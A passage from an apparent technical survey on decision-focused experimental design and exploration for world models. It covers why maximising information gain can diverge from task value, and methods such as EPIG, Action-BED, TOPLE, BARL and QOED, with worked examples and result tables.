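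*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) examines how well information gain tracks value. It is about choosing which computation a search program should run next, but the mathematics also covers experiments whose only effect is to inform a later decision. The paper constructs problems in which the most informative option has an arbitrarily small fraction of the best available value. It also proves that an option can't have much value if it gives little information about what determines the loss. A standard inequality gives a limit of this kind. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on θ, the value is at most √(I/2), where I is the information about θ in nats. An experiment that provides 0.001 bits therefore can't be worth more than about 0.02. A very low EIG about what determines the loss is a good reason to skip an experiment, but a high EIG isn't sufficient reason to run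 it.

### Measuring uncertainty by the decision

The value of information can be written as a reduction in uncertainty, provided the measure of uncertainty fits the decision. Let z be the unknown and ℓ(a, z) the loss from taking decision a. The *generalised entropy* of a belief p is the lowest expected loss that the agent can achieve while holding that belief:

h[p] = min_a E_p [ ℓ(a, z) ]

The idea goes back to work by Morris DeGroot in 1962. An experiment's value is then the present generalised entropy minus the expected generalised entropy after the outcome. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* gives two familiar cases, and the switch provides a third:

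- If the agent must guess a number and pays the squared error, its best guess is the mean, and h is the variance.
- If the agent must report a probability for each possible value of z and pays −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true one, its best report is its own belief, and h is the ordinary entropy.
- If the agent must pick one option and pays 1 for a mistake, its best choice is the most likely option, and h is the probability that this choice is wrong.

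EIG therefore equals the value of information for one particular decision, which is reporting probabilities that are graded with a logarithmic score. Tuisov states this as a theorem for a single experiment. If the agent in the room had to make such a report about the wiring and the pattern together, it should press the panel first.

The shapes of these functions explain why 0.115 bits could be worthless. Let p be the agent's probability that the wiring is direct. Ordinary entropy is a concave curve in p, so any test that moves p reduces it on average. The probability of a mistake rises linearly until p = 0.5 and then falls linearly. The average of points on a straight line lies on the same line, so a test that moves p from 0.95 to either 0.994 or 0.68 leaves the average probability of a mistake at 0.05. A test reduces the expected loss only if some result moves p across 0.5.

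Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth (2026) prove in *ACTION-BED* that every measure of uncertainty in this family corresponds to at least one decision problem. A designer who picks expected information gain (EIG) because no task has been specified is therefore still optimising for a task, which may not resemble the real one.

The largest information gain does sometimes improve decisions, as in the purely scientific experiments that Lindley had in mind. The first experiment in *Active Inference with People*, by Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026), aimed to estimate people's ability accurately from a test. Choosing questions adaptively cut the number needed by 30–40%. Their second experiment looked for the best of several treatments, so they added each treatment's expected benefit to its information gain.

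### From parameters to losses

Researchers have moved the target of experiments closer to the decision in stages. The BALD score, covered in the earlier section on EIG, targets the model's parameters, which are furthest from the decision.

The next target is the model's predictions for the inputs it will face in use. David MacKay proposed this in 1992 under another name. Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal (2021) revived it in *Test Distribution—Aware Active Learning* as the *expected predictive information gain* (EPIG). If x* is an input drawn at random from those the model will face, and y* is its outcome, then

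EPIG(x) = E_x* [ H[y* | x*] − E_y H[y* | x*, x, y] ]

The formula is the EIG about y* instead of the parameters.

EPIG can guide learning even when the agent can't collect data on the cases it needs to predict. Kirsch and colleagues give the example of researchers who want to predict the structures of complex human proteins but can crystallise only simpler ones. EPIG selects the simpler proteins whose structures are expected to provide the most information about the complex ones.

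*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* shows that an agent can gain a lot of information about a model but almost none about the predictions it needs to make. Suppose a model must learn an unknown smooth curve and will make predictions only for inputs between 0 and 1. Nearby points on the curve have similar heights, but distant points are almost unrelated. If the agent takes 100 readings at intervals of 100, from 100 to 10,000, each reading provides half a bit about the curve, for a total of 50 bits. Essentially none of that information concerns the interval from 0 to 1. With more readings, spaced further apart, the total information about the curve grows without limit while the information about that interval shrinks to zero.

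Even when every reading is relevant, readings can provide more information about the quantity being estimated than about the next reading. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (2011) found that this gap grows rapidly with the number of independent readings. Suppose an agent is estimating an average, and both its prior and the noise in each reading have a variance of 1. One reading provides 0.5 bits about the average and 0.21 bits about the next reading. A hundred readings provide 3.33 bits about the average but only 0.49 bits about the next reading, because noise in the next reading limits how predictable it can be.

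In experiments, BALD made worse choices as the pool of available inputs grew. A larger pool contains more strange examples, and the model tends to be most uncertain about these. An agent exploring a large environment may have the same problem, because it can nearly always find something stranger to look at.

Better predictions can also be irrelevant to the decision. A doctor choosing between three treatments gains little from a more accurate forecast for one that almost certainly isn't the best. In *Targeted Active Learning for Bayesian Decision-Making* (2021), Filstroff, Sundin and colleagues therefore measure information about which decision is best. Their method draws many plausible models from the posterior and counts how often each treatment is best for the patient. These frequencies form a probability distribution over the treatments, and the method picks the query expected to reduce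 that distribution's entropy most. This takes a lot of computation because the method retrains a model for every candidate query and every simulated answer.

This target still doesn't account for how much is at stake. Suppose an agent will face two choices. The first is between two routes, one of which pays 0.51 and the other 0.50, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The second is between two machines, one of which pays 1 and the other 0, and the agent is 80% sure which one pays. Learning which route is better provides 1 bit of information about the best decision and raises expected earnings by 0.005. Learning which machine pays provides 0.72 bits and raises them by 0.2. An agent that maximizes bits would investigate the routes, even though learning about the machines would raise its expected earnings 40 times as much.

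The remaining step is to target the expected payoff or loss directly. In *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making*, Huang, Acerbi and colleagues (2024) score an experiment by how much it raises the expected utility of the best decision, a quantity also known as the value of information. They train a network to choose experiments that improve the final decision, so it can choose an early experiment that helps only later.

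### Choosing data for a particular loss

The generalised entropy is usually hard to compute, because the agent has to search for the best decision after every possible outcome. *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth, 2026) shows that a formula can replace this search for a large family of losses whose best decision is a plain or weighted average. This family includes squared error and logarithmic loss.

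For example, suppose a quantity is equally likely to be 0 or 2, and squared errors count three times as much when it is 2. The best prediction is the weighted mean, 1.5, which gives an expected loss of 0.5 × 1.5² + 0.5 × 3 × 0.5² = 1.5. The formula gives the same loss without a search for the best prediction, by multiplying the average weight (2) by the variance under the weighted probabilities (0.75).

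Huang and colleagues first tested their method on a curve with one input. The model started with three readings and chose 25 more. In one version all errors counted equally, and in the other errors counted more where the curve was high. The table gives the average loss over 25 runs.

| How the readings were chosen | Squared error | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.92 | 343 |
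| To reduce squared error | 0.34 | 107 |
| To reduce weighted squared error | 1.59 | 72 |

Each method did best on the loss it targeted. Targeting the weighted loss cut that loss by a third, but the ordinary error was more than four times as large as when the method targeted ordinary error, and larger than with random readings. Choosing data for the wrong task can therefore give worse results than choosing it at random.

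The same pattern appeared with real data on concrete, yachts and house prices. For house prices, Huang and colleagues also tried a loss that penalizes overestimates much more than underestimates, and matching the data to the loss often made about a tenfold difference. In three classification problems, they gave two classes 50 times the weight of the others. The method that accounted for these weights collected more examples of those two classes and achieved a lower weighted loss. In all these experiments, the learner chose one label at a time from a pool, so the results don't show how the method would work for an agent that has to travel to its data.

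Action-BED, the method of Rossa and colleagues, handles whole series of experiments. It trains two neural networks together: a design policy that chooses each experiment and an action policy that makes the final decision. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw a true value of the unknown from the prior.
2. Simulate the series of experiments, with the design policy choosing each one.
3. Give the complete results to the action policy, which makes a decision.
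4. Calculate the loss, and adjust both networks to reduce it.

This works because finding the best decision for each possible set of results is equivalent to finding the best single function from results to decisions. The method needs only a simulator and a loss function that suit gradient-based training, not a posterior or an estimate of entropy.

Rossa and colleagues compared Action-BED with Deep Adaptive Design and ALINE, which both train their design policies to maximise information. For each of those two methods, they froze the trained design policy and then trained an action policy on the data it collected. Each cell of the table gives a lower bound on the information gained, in nats, followed by the loss on the task.

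| Task | Action-BED | Deep Adaptive Design | ALINE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden sources (squared error × 100) | 11.63 / 0.55 | 12.94 / 5.6 | 14.83 / 0.21 | 8.27 / 22.4 |
| Pendulum (weighted squared error × 1,000) | 3.33 / 3.5 | 3.82 / 4.4 | 2.23 / 7.1 | 1.42 / 12.6 |
| Double pendulum (squared error × 10,000) | 10.73 / 1.11 | 11.37 / 2.10 | 9.28 / 11.2 | 8.26 / 20.0 |

On the first two tasks, Deep Adaptive Design gathered more information than Action-BED but made worse estimates. Its error was about ten times as large for the hidden sources. The double pendulum results show the same pattern, but the bounds on information are too loose to be sure which method gathered more.

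The better estimates could have come from a better action policy rather than better data. For the hidden sources, Rossa and colleagues checked this by applying the same posterior-based decision procedure to each method's data, and the methods' ranking stayed the same.

ALINE is an exception. It maximises information, yet it located the hidden sources most accurately, using about 2.5 times as much computation as Action-BED. Rossa and colleagues suggest that ALINE benefited from receiving a reward after every measurement, whereas Action-BED learns only from the final loss. If so, a policy trained well to maximise information can outperform one trained less well to minimise the final loss.

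Ignoring irrelevant information explains only part of Action-BED's advantage. In another version of the hidden-source task, the loss kept rewarding improvements to estimates that were already accurate. Action-BED then gathered at least 17.14 nats of information, more than either method designed to maximise it. This is probably because the contrastive bound has a ceiling, which weakens the training signal once the gain is large.

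In a test with handwritten digits, the policy could look at five small patches of an image before naming the digit. Deep Adaptive Design, which maximised information about the whole image, led to 81.8% accuracy. A variant that maximised information about the digit's identity reached 95.1%, and Action-BED reached 97.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came with the switch from the whole image to the digit's identity. Action-BED used a logarithmic loss in this test, so it too was trained to gain information about the digit's identity, and its extra 2.3 points probably reflect easier training.

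### When the coming tasks are unknown

The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute, because people often build a world model so they can reuse it for tasks they haven't thought of yet. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of a robot arm that must learn dozens of tasks without exploring again for each one, and a regulator who wants to check a system against several safety criteria after the data have been collected.

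Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) formalised this problem in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. The agent first explores without any reward. Someone then gives it a reward function, and it must plan using only the data it has. The aim is for the data to be good enough for every possible reward function at once. Their method for environments with finitely many states works as follows:

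1. For each state and time step, reward the agent only for being there, and use a standard algorithm to learn policies that reach it.
2. Repeatedly pick one of these policies at random, follow it and record what happens.
3. Estimate the transition probabilities from the data.
4. Plan with these estimates for whatever reward function arrives.

The agent can ignore states that no policy is likely to reach, because they contribute little to any plan. After enough episodes, the agent can, with high probability, find a policy within ε of the best for any number of reward functions, even if someone chooses those functions after seeing the data.

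The price is a larger amount of data. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and H the length of an episode. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of episodes needed is about

- SAH²/ε² if the agent knows the reward function in advance
- at least S²AH²/ε² if the data must serve every reward function

In the worst case, exploring enough to plan for every reward function takes about S times as many episodes as exploring for one, where S is the number of states. To plan for one, the agent needs to estimate a single number for each state and action, the average value of what follows, but to plan for all of them it must estimate the probability of every possible next state. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) reports that the extra factor disappears in reward-agnostic exploration, a slightly weaker requirement in which, roughly, the reward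 functions are fixed before exploration begins but unknown to the agent.

These results support broad exploration, but they don't show that an agent should maximise EIG. Jin and colleagues' method spreads visits according to how easily the agent can reach each state, not how much it can learn there, so a hundred panels with 3 bits each would not draw the agent away from the switch in the same way.

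*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) compares information-seeking with methods that track uncertainty about each action's value. The measure is *regret*, the total reward an agent loses over time relative to the best policy. The first result concerns agents that add information gain to reward, as in the active inference score described earlier. After N tries of an action, the error in its estimated value shrinks roughly as 1/√N, but the information from one more try shrinks as 1/N. After 100 tries, these are about 0.1 and 0.01, and after 10,000 tries they are 0.01 and 0.0001. If unlucky early results make the best action look poor, the information bonus may fade before the agent tries that action often enough to correct the mistake. In the worst case, regret keeps growing at the same rate forever.

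Taking the square root of the information gain, with suitable scaling, fixes this. But if the reward function stays the same, the corrected agent still has no better guarantee than one that counts visits. Seeking information has an advantage over tracking values only when someone chooses new goals after looking at the agent's data. A method that tracks uncertainty about values has reliable error margins for any goal fixed in advance, but not for one chosen in response to the data. With goals chosen this way, the method's worst-case total regret over K episodes grows at least as fast as K/ln K, so its average loss per episode shrinks very slowly, if at all. The corrected information-seeker's total regret grows only about as fast as √K. The same result applies to agents that set their own goals based on what they have seen.

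Kandemir and Çelikok also describe a general version of the panel. Some agents group situations into abstract states and learn which observations each state can produce. If such an agent is curious about those observations, it may keep choosing a worse action only because that action leads to many different ones.

Most designers probably know something about their agent's future tasks. The designer of a kitchen robot may not know which meals it will cook, but does know that it will handle pans more often than it will predict reflections on the window. EPIG can use such knowledge, expressed as a probability distribution over likely situations. The experiments with weighted errors suggest that this distribution should stay broad if the designer is unsure of it.

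### More informative data and fixed rules

A theorem that David Blackwell published in the early 1950s supports part of the argument that extra information from maximizing EIG can do no harm beyond some wasted effort. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) explain it in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*. In Blackwell's sense, one experiment is more informative than another if someone who doesn't know the truth could imitate the second by adding noise to the results of the first. For example, a test of the switch that is right 90% of the time is more informative than one that is right 80% of the time, because randomly flipping one in eight of its readings produces 80% accuracy. Blackwell proved that this condition holds exactly when the first experiment is at least as good as the second for every decision problem, provided the decision-maker always takes the best action given its beliefs.

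When one experiment is more informative than another in Blackwell's sense, EIG and the value of information both rank it at least as high. Their rankings can differ only for pairs that the theorem doesn't rank, such as testing the switch and observing the panel's pattern. Adding noise to the result of either one can't reproduce the other, so neither is more informative in Blackwell's sense. EIG still ranks them, but the theorem doesn't imply that the experiment with more bits is better.

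The theorem also assumes a decision-maker that responds perfectly to what it learns. Iqbal and Rainforth prove that more informative data can lead to worse decisions when the decision-maker instead applies a fixed rule to the data.

For example, suppose the agent with the switch is again 95% sure that the wiring is direct, but its planner wrongly treats the wiring as reversed whenever the probability of that exceeds 20%. Without a test, the agent chooses "direct" and is wrong 5% of the time. A "reversed" reading from the 90% reliable test raises the probability of reversed wiring to 32%, so the planner switches, although "direct" is still the better choice. The agent therefore always follows the reading and is wrong 10% of the time, so one accurate and relevant test doubles its error rate. After two tests, it switches only if both read "reversed", and its error rate falls to 1.9%, the same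 as for an ideal planner.

Iqbal and Rainforth give an exact condition for when this can happen. Let b be the belief after the data are in, and suppose the rule's decision f(b) depends only on b. The rule's expected loss at that belief is

r(b) = E_b [ ℓ(f(b), z) ]

If the unknown has finitely many possible values, more informative data never hurt on average if and only if r is concave, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes above the graph. Concavity prevents harm because the possible beliefs after an experiment always average out to the belief before it, and spreading beliefs around their average cannot raise the expected loss when r is concave. The generalised entropy of an ideal decision-maker is always concave, but the overreacting planner's r is not, because it jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 when the probability of reversed wiring passes 20%.

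The expected loss under a fixed rule has two parts:

loss under the rule = loss with ideal decisions + incompatibility cost

The *incompatibility cost* is the extra loss that arises because the rule doesn't make the best use of the data. For the overreacting planner with one test, each part is 0.05. An agent can lower this cost by choosing experiments whose data its decision rule handles well. Compared with the best design for the actual rule, designing experiments as if the rule were ideal adds no more loss than the incompatibility cost of the resulting design.

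In one of Iqbal and Rainforth's experiments, a manufacturer inspects goods before a sceptical customer decides whether to accept them. The customer suspects four of the 16 zones in each batch and accepts only if at least 80% sure that the batch is good. A policy trained on the customer's rule made 96% of its first five inspections in the suspected zones, while Action-BED, which assumes that the manufacturer will make the decision, made 15% there. The average loss was 0.265 for the policy trained on the customer's rule, 0.524 for random inspection and 0.648 for Action-BED. Action-BED stopped as soon as the manufacturer would have been convinced, which was usually too soon to convince the customer. Forcing it to use its whole inspection budget lowered its loss to 0.414.

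In a simulated drug trial, the best single-stage design would be to run no trial if the regulator shared the company's beliefs and goals. But the simulated regulator applied statistical tests, under which this design was worth nothing and designs made for those tests were worth about €58 million.

### Agents with imperfect planners

Every practical agent has an imperfect decision rule. Its model is approximate, it searches only some of the possible plans, and it may pick a plan because the model is wrong about it. Blackwell's theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that better data will improve the agent's behaviour. For example, new data might correct the model's predictions about the start of a bad plan but not about the end, and the planner may then choose that plan over a safer one.

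Hansen and Wang's result with random actions could be an example of this, though their experiment wasn't designed to test it. Iqbal and Rainforth ran a more controlled comparison. They trained two image classifiers that differed only in how their training images were measured, then froze both. They then trained a policy to choose measurements for one classifier, and it worked less well with the other, especially when accurate measurements were scarce. Rossa and colleagues found a similar dependence in Action-BED. Pairing a design policy with an action policy from a different training run made the final estimates substantially worse.

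Imperfect learning also makes the scores unreliable. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) examines three formulas for EPIG that are equal when an agent updates its beliefs exactly. Under a common approximation that treats a model's parameters as independent, the three formulas give different scores for the same experiment. This happens even in simple linear regression, where all three can be calculated without estimation error. An agent that uses such an approximation may therefore rank experiments differently depending on which formula it uses.

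One response is to judge data by how the planner uses them. A designer with a simulator can let the agent collect data, update its model and plan as usual, then reward the exploration policy for the resulting performance. Iqbal and Rainforth's method only requires that the decision rule can be run, so in principle the rule could include both the model's training and the planner. For a large world model, that would mean repeating the training many times, which may use more resources than the data would save. In simpler cases, changing the planner or the collection rule may be enough. The designer of the overreacting agent could raise its threshold from 20% to 50%, or have it test the switch twice before acting.

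## Learning only the dynamics a controller needs

A designer can work out which errors in the model would most harm the *controller*, the policy or planner that chooses the agent's actions, and collect data to reduce them. This avoids repeating the agent's whole training for every candidate experiment. A parameter is *control-relevant* if its value changes which action is best. Engineers usually give a controller a *cost* to keep low, such as the distance from a target plus the energy used. A natural measure of a parameter's relevance is how much an error in it would raise that cost.

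A drone that has to hover in one place will climb or sink if its model is wrong about rotor thrust. An error in the model's air resistance has very little effect, because a hovering drone hardly moves.

### Accurate models and poor controllers

World-model training usually doesn't account for this difference. The model learns to predict recorded transitions as accurately as possible, and a planner then uses it to pursue a reward that wasn't used in training. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem *objective mismatch*.

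Suppose a robot must cross a narrow plank and will fall if its model is wrong by more than 2 centimetres there. One model is wrong by 1 centimetre in each of 100 situations. Another is exactly right in 99 of them but wrong by 5 centimetres in the middle of the plank. The second model has the lower mean squared error, 0.25 compared with 1, but a robot using it falls.

Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot. On data from across the state space, a model's accuracy had no clear relationship with the reward its planner earned. They then took a cart-and-pole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for small changes to its last layer that would lower the reward without making its predictions less accurate. The altered model earned 98, although its accuracy on held-out data had slightly improved. Because they searched for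 this failure deliberately, the test shows that such models exist but not how often ordinary training produces them.

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, give two reasons for the mismatch. A policy may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, or it may act in ways that never expose an inaccurate model's errors. To fix this, they train the model and the policy together on a single objective, a lower bound on the reward the policy earns in the real environment. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) survey many other remedies in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

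### Models that only have to give correct values

One remedy begins with what a planner calculates from its model. Many planners need only the value of each action, which is the immediate reward plus the value of wherever the action leads. For a policy π and a function v that gives the value of each state, the calculation is

(T_π v)(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

where π chooses the action a, the model supplies the reward r and the next state s′, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models *value equivalent* for a set of policies and value functions if this calculation gives the same answer with both, for every policy and function in the set.

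For example, suppose a push sends a ball into the left or right pocket of a table with equal probability, and either pocket is worth 5 points. A model that always predicts the left pocket is wrong about the dynamics, but it correctly values the push at 5.

As the set of policies and value functions grows, fewer models remain adequate, until only the true one is left. In an environment with ten states, a model has ten probabilities for each state and action. These sum to one, so nine are free to vary. Each value function the model has to get right adds one equation, so nine sufficiently different value functions fix all the probabilities.

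Value equivalence matters most when a model is too small to represent everything in the environment. Grimm and colleagues prove that the model with the most accurate predictions may not be value equivalent to the environment, even when another model of the same kind is. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) adds that models trained to produce correct values can outperform conventional models of equal capacity. Grimm and colleagues think the principle also helps explain the success of systems such as the game-playing program MuZero.

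Value equivalence specifies what a model must get right, but an agent that is still learning must also decide where to collect data.

### Weighting each error by its cost

Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021), in *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems*, derive a rule for collecting data from the controller's cost. Let e be the list of errors in the agent's parameter estimates, and suppose the agent uses the controller that would be best if those estimates were exact. When the errors are small, and leaving constant factors aside,

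extra cost ≈ eᵀ H e

The matrix H, called the *model-task Hessian*, measures how sharply the cost curves upwards as the estimates move away from the truth. The formula has no term proportional to e because the cost curve is flat at its lowest point, where the estimates are correct. For the hovering drone, H might have a weight of 1 for thrust and 0.01 for air resistance. An error of 0.1 in the thrust would then add 0.01 to the cost, while an equal error in the air resistance would add 0.0001.

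The agent doesn't know its errors, but it can predict their typical size from the Fisher information matrix F, since the covariance of good estimates is about F⁻¹. The expected extra cost is therefore about

tr(H F⁻¹)

where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. If every parameter had the same weight, this would be A-optimality.

Suppose the drone can make 100 measurements, each of either thrust or air resistance, with a noise variance of 1. With n measurements of thrust and m of air resistance, the expected extra cost is 1/n + 0.01/m. An even split gives 0.0202. The best split is proportional to the square roots of the weights 1 and 0.01, or about 91 to 9, and gives 0.0121. Air resistance still gets nine measurements because the first few greatly reduce a large error.

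An agent that maximised its expected information gain about both parameters, and was equally unsure of each, would split its measurements evenly between them and need about 167 to match what the best split achieves with 100. With two parameters, choosing the best split can at most halve the measurements needed. The possible saving grows with the number of irrelevant parameters. If only one in fifty mattered, an even split would need fifty times as many measurements as the best split.

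In practice H depends on the true parameters, which the agent is trying to learn. Wagenmaker and colleagues' algorithm, TOPLE, therefore alternates between estimating the parameters and choosing experiments:

1. Drive the system with random inputs and estimate its parameters.
2. Calculate H as if the estimates were correct.
3. Find the inputs that should make tr(H F⁻¹) smallest, within a limit on their average power.
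4. Apply those inputs for twice as long as in the previous round, update the estimates and return to step 2.

TOPLE applies to stable linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the input, plus Gaussian noise. With enough data, its extra loss is within a constant factor of the lowest that any method could guarantee for systems close to the true one.

The paper also shows how much an agent can lose by ignoring the task. In one example, all the coordinates of the state behave alike, but deviations in one of them are penalized much more heavily. Exploring to estimate the whole system as accurately as possible then leads to an extra cost larger than TOPLE's by a factor of about the number of coordinates. In another example, one coordinate responds strongly to inputs, which makes it both easy to measure and the main source of cost. TOPLE therefore measures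 it most precisely, while methods designed for equal accuracy everywhere mostly explore the other coordinates, which are harder to measure. The ratio of those methods' extra cost to TOPLE's can be arbitrarily large.

An agent that tries to perform well while it is still learning ends up with a worse controller. If its total regret after T steps grows only as √T, the best possible rate, the performance gap between its final controller and the optimal one shrinks no faster than 1/√T, whereas TOPLE's gap shrinks as 1/T. After 10,000 steps, ignoring constants, those gaps would be 0.01 and 0.0001.

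### Reaching the states that matter

In a linear system, random inputs eventually reveal every parameter. In a nonlinear system, a parameter may have no effect except in a small region that random inputs almost never reach. Wagenmaker, Shi and Jamieson (2023), in *Optimal Exploration for Model-Based RL in Nonlinear Systems*, extend the method to this case and illustrate it with a state x that is a single number:

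next x = a₁x + a₂u + a₃φ₁(x) + a₄φ₂(x) + … + a₁₂φ₁₀(x) + noise

Here u is the input, and each φ is a bump that is zero except within 0.1 of its centre. The agent knows the shapes and positions of the ten bumps but none of the twelve coefficients. It tries to minimize the squared distance from the centre of the first bump plus a small penalty on the input.

A good controller brings x to the first bump and keeps it there, so it needs an accurate value of a₃. If it used 0 instead of the true value of −3, it would throw x about 3 units off target each time x reached the bump. It does not need the nine coefficients a₄ to a₁₂ because it does not keep x near the other bumps.

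Wagenmaker and colleagues compared three ways to explore. The first agent used random inputs, which rarely brought x to the first bump, so it could not learn a₃. The second planned its inputs to learn all the coefficients equally well, and spent much of its time at the nine irrelevant bumps. Neither found a good controller in the experiment, although the second would have eventually. The third agent, which minimised tr(H F⁻¹), visited the first bump often enough to find a nearly optimal controller.

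An agent can't choose the best data directly because it doesn't know which states it can reach. The 2023 method turns the problem into a series of ordinary control tasks. It calculates which transitions would reduce tr(H F⁻¹) fastest, then uses reinforcement learning to train the agent, rewarding it for producing those transitions. It then adds the new data and recalculates the rewards.

In simulations of a simplified drone and a car, this approach needed about half as much data as the competing methods. The drone's extra cost fell to 10 in fewer than 20 episodes, while random inputs and uniform learning each took more than 40.

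These systems are much simpler than most learned world models. The theory assumes that the agent knows the features, such as the bumps, and only has to learn their coefficients. Computing H also requires differentiating the best controller with respect to the model's parameters. Wagenmaker and colleagues expect the approach to work with deep networks but leave that for future research.

### Information about the best trajectory

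In 2021, Mehta and colleagues proposed Bayesian active reinforcement learning (BARL), which doesn't need a weight for each parameter. It gathers information about the *optimal trajectory*, the sequence of states that the best policy would pass through. They chose the trajectory rather than the policy because a policy also specifies what to do in states that the agent will never visit.

BARL uses the outcome form of the EIG. If D is the data so far, τ* the optimal trajectory and s′ the result of trying action a in state s, then

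EIG(s, a) = H[s′ | D] − E_τ* H[s′ | D, τ*]

where H is entropy again, not the matrix from the last two sections. The algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Draw several complete models of the dynamics from the posterior.
2. Plan with each model to find the trajectory that would be best if that model were true.
3. For each candidate state and action, measure how uncertain the result is now, and how uncertain it would be on average if the transitions in one of those trajectories were added to the data.
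4. Query the candidate with the largest difference.
5. Add the result to the data and update the posterior.

In one test, an agent had to find a safe path between two pools of lava. A query in a distant corner scores close to zero, even if the dynamics there are very uncertain, because knowing the best path would not help predict them. A query between the pools scores higher because knowing the path helps a great deal in predicting the dynamics there.

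The clearest evidence came from a simulated robot arm task, which BARL solved with 251 queries while an agent that always queried the most uncertain transition failed. BARL's model was much worse than the other agent's at predicting randomly chosen transitions but much better at predicting the ones its planner used. On the lava task, BARL needed 11 queries and the uncertainty-seeking agent needed 41. PETS, a well-known method of the time that plans with an ensemble of neural networks, needed 600 samples. Part of the gap between PETS and BARL is unrelated to the choice of target, because PETS used a different model and couldn't query states freely.

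BARL did not perform best on every task. It needed 96 queries to control the pressure of a simulated fusion plasma, while an agent that aimed for the highest expected reward needed 36 samples.

BARL must be able to query any state. In 2022, Mehta and colleagues removed this requirement with Trajectory Information Planning (TIP), which plans a sequence of actions from the agent's current state. TIP scores each sequence by how much information its results would jointly provide about the optimal trajectory. The agent carries out its plans by model-predictive control, and when exploration ends, it plans for reward instead.

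The table compares TIP with two agents that used the same kind of model and the same planning algorithm but had different goals. It gives the median number of transitions before an agent performed as well as a planner that knew the true dynamics.

| Task | Optimal trajectory (TIP) | All dynamics | Highest expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 21 | 36 | 46 |
| Cart and pole | 131 | 161 | 201 |
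| Plasma pressure | 46 | 276 | 76 |
| Plasma pressure and rotation | 201 | over 500 | over 500 |
| Robot arm | 251 | over 1,000 | 751 |

TIP needed the least data on all five tasks. It needed slightly less than the agent that studied all the dynamics on the two simplest tasks, and much less on the other three, which have more dimensions and therefore more dynamics that aren't useful to learn. On the plasma pressure and robot arm tasks, seeking reward worked better than seeking information about all the dynamics. Adding up the information from each step, which counts shared information more than once, increased the data needed on every task.

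Both methods depend on a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions that gives exact uncertainties but becomes slow with large datasets or many dimensions. They also must solve the whole planning problem for every sampled model. Both papers assume the agent knows the reward function.

An agent that seeks information about the trajectory, like one that seeks information about which decision is best, ignores how much a wrong choice would matter. It may therefore use measurements to choose between two nearly equal routes. The matrix H would give the difference between them almost no weight.

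### Parameters that the data can reveal

A robot may have too many physical parameters to learn from a short trial. The simulated humanoid in *Learning What Matters* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 119, including masses, friction coefficients, and joint and motor properties. The paper's method, Quasi-Optimal Experimental Design (QOED), concentrates on the parameters it can estimate from the data.

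QOED first estimates the parameters and computes the Fisher information matrix. Its eigenvectors are combinations of parameters, and each eigenvalue measures how much information the data contain about one combination. QOED drops the combinations with low eigenvalues. It then picks a small set of individual parameters, termed "critical", that contribute strongly to the remaining combinations without duplicating one another.

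The parameters that QOED leaves out still affect the robot's motion and can be confused with the selected ones. QOED therefore divides F into blocks, with k for the selected parameters and n for the rest, and rewards the robot for

tr( F_kk − F_kn F_nn⁻¹ F_nk )

The subtracted term removes the part of the information that changes in the other parameters could explain equally well.

For example, suppose a robot has selected a box's mass to learn, but not its friction. A push provides 10 units of information about each, but a heavier box and a rougher box respond almost alike, so the off-diagonal entry of F is 9. After the correction, the push provides only 10 − 9²/10 = 1.9 units about mass. Lifting the box provides 5 units about mass, and all 5 remain after the correction because friction doesn't affect the result. The correction therefore changes the robot's choice from pushing the box to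 lifting it.

In simulation, the error in predicting the robots' motion was 35.23% lower with QOED than with a method designed to gain information about all the parameters, and 21.98% lower than with a version that selected parameters but omitted the correction. The paper's abstract attributes the first reduction to selecting parameters and the second to the correction, but the first comparison includes both, so selection alone accounts for less than 35.23%. The all-parameter method used T-optimality, which can neglect some parameters entirely, so an agent that maximised the EIG itself might have been a stronger baseline.

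QOED made better predictions even though its parameter estimates were about as inaccurate overall as those of the other two methods. Yu and colleagues attribute this to some parameters affecting predictions more than others. On the humanoid, QOED selected 16 parameters, which accounted for 53.1% of the prediction error. In another test, a real robot arm had to measure three cubes and then balance a stack of them. QOED succeeded in 89% of trials, compared with 17% for the version without the correction and 8% for the method designed to gather information about all the parameters.

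However, a parameter can be easy to identify without being relevant to control. In the room with three devices, one press is enough to identify the panel's pattern exactly, but the pattern doesn't affect how to use the switch. Conversely, the friction of ice that a robot has yet to cross may determine whether the robot falls, but QOED would leave it out because the data so far contain no information about it. QOED does add the task's reward to its information reward when it trains a policy, but it chooses the "critical" parameters based only on F, not on how much an error would harm task performance.

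### Learning what to represent

Methods that weight parameters need a list of parameters, but an agent that learns from camera images must first work out which features of the scene to track. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* presents MIST-WM, which learns a compact state for each task and collects data to learn what that state should include.

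MIST-WM takes the latent state of the Dreamer world model and multiplies each number in it by a gate between 0 and 1. The training objective favours gates that keep whatever helps predict the task's reward, and penalises keeping more than necessary. The policy receives only the gated state.

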